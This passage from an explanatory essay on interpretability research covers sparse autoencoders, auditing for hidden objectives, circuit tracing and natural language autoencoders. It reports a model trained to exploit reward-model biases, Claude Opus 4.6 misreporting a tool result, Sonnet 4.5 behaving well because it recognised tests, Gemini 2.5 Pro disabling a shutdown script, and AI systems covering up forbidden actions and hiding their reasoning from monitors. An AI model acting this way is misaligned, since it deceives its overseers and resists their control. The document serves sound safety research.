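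*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes an ongoing debate between this pragmatic approach and a more ambitious one. Leo Gao, the first author of the TopK paper, has defended the ambitious approach. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding networks is far better than he had feared, because researchers can read the neurons directly. A list of neurons would at least cover a model's MLPs completely and leave no reconstruction error, but someone would still have to label every neuron accurately and rule out dangerous combinations of individually harmless neurons.

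### Finding a hidden objective

Other uses of SAEs start from a specific suspicion or end with a check that doesn't involve the SAE, so they can work even when the latents are incomplete and have odd boundaries.

The best-known example is an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the secret objective of getting high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that its training had never rewarded.

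Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three with access to its internals and training data all discovered the objective. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not discover the objective.

An SAE can help in such a game without listing every feature, because one latent that responds to text about reward models can be enough to lead a team to the right training documents. The team can then test the idea by asking the model for recipes and checking them for chocolate, so a mislabeled latent wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion.

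The game doesn't show that the teams needed SAEs, though. Semantic search also did well in a follow-up by researchers who already knew the answer. It turns the training documents and a query into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Marks later counted this result among those that had lowered his expectations, because it meant that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized. But semantic search requires the training data, which outside auditors often don't have, and someone has to think of a suitable query.

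### Removing a cue that no label isolates

SHIFT, the method Marks and others used on the biographies, removes a misleading cue from a classifier. Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses. On such data, the labels "nurse" and "woman" are identical, so a linear probe trained to detect gender would be the same as one trained to detect profession. The researchers could not separate the two with labels, but they could do it by reading latents:

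1. Train a classifier on the language model's activations, using the biased data.
2. Estimate which latents affect the classifier's answers most.
3. Have a person look at examples for each of these latents and decide whether it has to do with profession.
4. Switch off the latents that don't, and retrain the classifier if necessary.

The SAE can separate gender from profession because it was trained on much broader text, in which some nurses are men and some professors are women. If two properties always occurred together in that text too, the SAE's training would favor separating them no more than the probe's does.

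SHIFT can also work with imperfect latents. If the gender latents don't activate on some of the passages where gender matters, switching them off still removes much of the gender cue. SHIFT works less well if one latent mixes gender with profession, because the researcher then has to either keep some of the cue or lose useful information about profession.

Deleting gendered words also worked well on the biographies, but the only other technique Marks knows of that works under the same conditions as SHIFT is a type of network that must base its decisions on concepts people have named.

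His example of a harder case is a model that might have learned either the rule "give the answer I think is correct" or the rule "give the answer the human thinks is correct". Both rules lead to the same answer unless the people grading the answers are wrong, and in those cases the graders can't provide the labels that would separate the rules. There are also no words to delete, because the rules differ in how the model chooses its answer, not in the text.

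Researchers have since applied a similar idea during fine-tuning. In a project that Google DeepMind describes, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang fine-tuned a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training, without changing the data, so that it couldn't learn to rely on those concepts. The method also helped prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general.

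### Tracing how a model reached one answer

An SAE describes activations at one layer, but safety researchers often want to know how a model got from a prompt to an answer. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, investigates this with a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a sparse code, so it can replace the MLP's step in the computation. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can then replace several nearly identical latents in successive layers.

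To explain an answer, researchers run the model on the prompt and record which latents are active. They then calculate how much each latent contributes to later ones. If latent i has strength zᵢ and adds the direction dᵢ to the residual stream, its direct contribution to a later latent j on the same token is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where eⱼ is the later latent's encoder weights. A latent with strength 2 and a dot product of 0.4 contributes 0.8, for example. Attention carries contributions from one token to another, and the researchers keep it fixed at the pattern it had on this prompt. They discard the smallest contributions, and what remains is called an attribution graph.

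Even a pruned graph can have many latents with nearly the same meaning, so researchers group them by hand into units such as "numbers ending in 91". The commenter who compared SAEs with clustering algorithms liked this work partly because the researchers accept such manual corrections and no longer assume that the latents form a "true basis". Researchers can check the explanation by changing a group of latents in the model and seeing whether the answer changes as expected.

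Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used an attribution graph to investigate what looked like dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. In the graph, a latent for "ends in 91" was already active while the model processed the question, and it influenced the final answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" on the tool's output did. The model had apparently worked out the answer beforehand and used that answer instead of the tool's. This makes a planned deception less likely, though the report was still misleading.

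But an explanation of one answer may not apply to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five small models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. They then removed each task's circuit to see whether this hurt performance on that task more than on the others.

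| Parts | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large parts are therefore consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but change from one example to the next. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

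The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to estimate each part's effect. Li and Subramani compared two methods. For large parts, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined parts, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

A less worrying explanation for the low consistency is that science questions cover many subjects, so different latents should matter for different questions. Feature splitting would also make two similar computations look different, and Li and Subramani didn't group similar latents as researchers do in circuit tracing. They also used ordinary SAEs instead of cross-layer transcoders. Still, their results are a reason not to treat the circuit behind one deceptive answer as the model's general mechanism for deception. Consistency matters much less for investigating a single incident.

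### How much is approximate understanding worth?

Marks and a DeepMind researcher disagreed about how often data will fail to isolate the thinking that people want to oversee.

Google DeepMind's own opening example supports Marks. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. More realistic tests might fix this for a while, but a more capable model could learn to recognize those too. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and misaligned behavior reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

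But a single pair of contrasting prompts gave the best direction for this, and SAEs did no better. So the case is good evidence for working with a model's internals when data fall short, but not for using SAEs to do it.

DeepMind's researchers also question how often anyone needs to look inside a model. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not need an SAE or any other method that looks at activations.

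This approach works only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters. The commenter who made the clustering comparison thought black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, might not always be enough. That concern had grown by late 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

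Marks and the DeepMind team also disagree about what to conclude when a simple method does as well as an SAE. Marks tends to become less hopeful about interpretability in general, while the DeepMind team puts more of the blame on SAEs. The Sonnet 4.5 case fits the DeepMind team's view better, since interpretability was useful there but SAEs added nothing to a simpler way of finding a direction.

### The laboratories change course

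By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had given up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It now recommends choosing a task with measurable success, such as uncovering a hidden goal, and trying the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and says it made "significant tactical errors" by judging progress on reconstruction and sparsity. Lower reconstruction error was hard to interpret because nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering the unexpected, but not useful enough to justify how much the field had invested in them.

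Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its main goal had been to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. Lindsey says the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, though the team says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

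The most direct of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It replaces the SAE's list of latents with ordinary sentences. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. A second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training minimizes the familiar squared error:

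L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers train both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalize the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. Explained variance starts at about 0.3 to 0.4 and rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

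The descriptions have helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, they mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they found some.

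The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that isn't in the text. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to identify which claims are false. As with SAEs, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. The researchers could check only claims about the text, and claims about the model's reasoning may be less accurate.

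Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on the model from the 2025 auditing game. AI agents using the method found the cause of the model's misbehavior more often than agents with other tools. Agents using it could succeed without the training data, which semantic search requires.

Another of Anthropic's newer tools uses clustering directly. The J-lens shows which words an activation makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by clustering the activations at each layer and fitting a separate map to each cluster. They then combined the maps into one, mostly ignoring the clusters that gave poor results. The clusters only have to help filter out noise, so it doesn't matter whether they match anything the model represents.

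### The role SAEs keep

SAEs remain useful for suggesting explanations and for checking explanations that come from other tools. DeepMind's example of a discovery is a set of latents whose activity depends on whether the model has learned facts about a person or thing. Researchers came across them while studying false answers. Steering with these latents made the model give made-up facts about unfamiliar things, or answer simple questions with "I don't know".

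SAEs can help check the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce, because an SAE's output is limited to a fixed list of latents and can't contain made-up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that active latents generally supported the descriptions. But the descriptions were often more specific than any latent, and SAEs have unpredictable gaps in the concepts they cover, so a claim without a matching latent could still be true.

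Anthropic's researchers also use SAEs to investigate worrying conversations. They look for important latents in a conversation, then use them as probes to monitor other conversations or as parts of an attribution graph. The main difficulty is the large number of latent activations, many of which concern grammar or individual words.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce the number of latent activations to interpret by averaging the model's activations over a turn of the conversation and training an SAE on the averages. With an L0 of 50, a 500-token answer then has 50 latent activations to interpret instead of 25,000. In a test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the turn-averaged SAE was related to wrong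 answers in number puzzles.

Another language model chose the turn-averaged latents over ordinary ones as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using the turn-averaged latents, compared with 95% using ordinary latents, which often reveal specific words.

Averaging favors properties that last for a whole turn. In a 500-token turn, a feature with a strength of 0.3 on every token averages 0.3, while one with a strength of 1 on only five tokens averages 0.01. A turn-averaged SAE could therefore miss a single deceptive sentence in a long answer, which an ordinary SAE would be more likely to catch.
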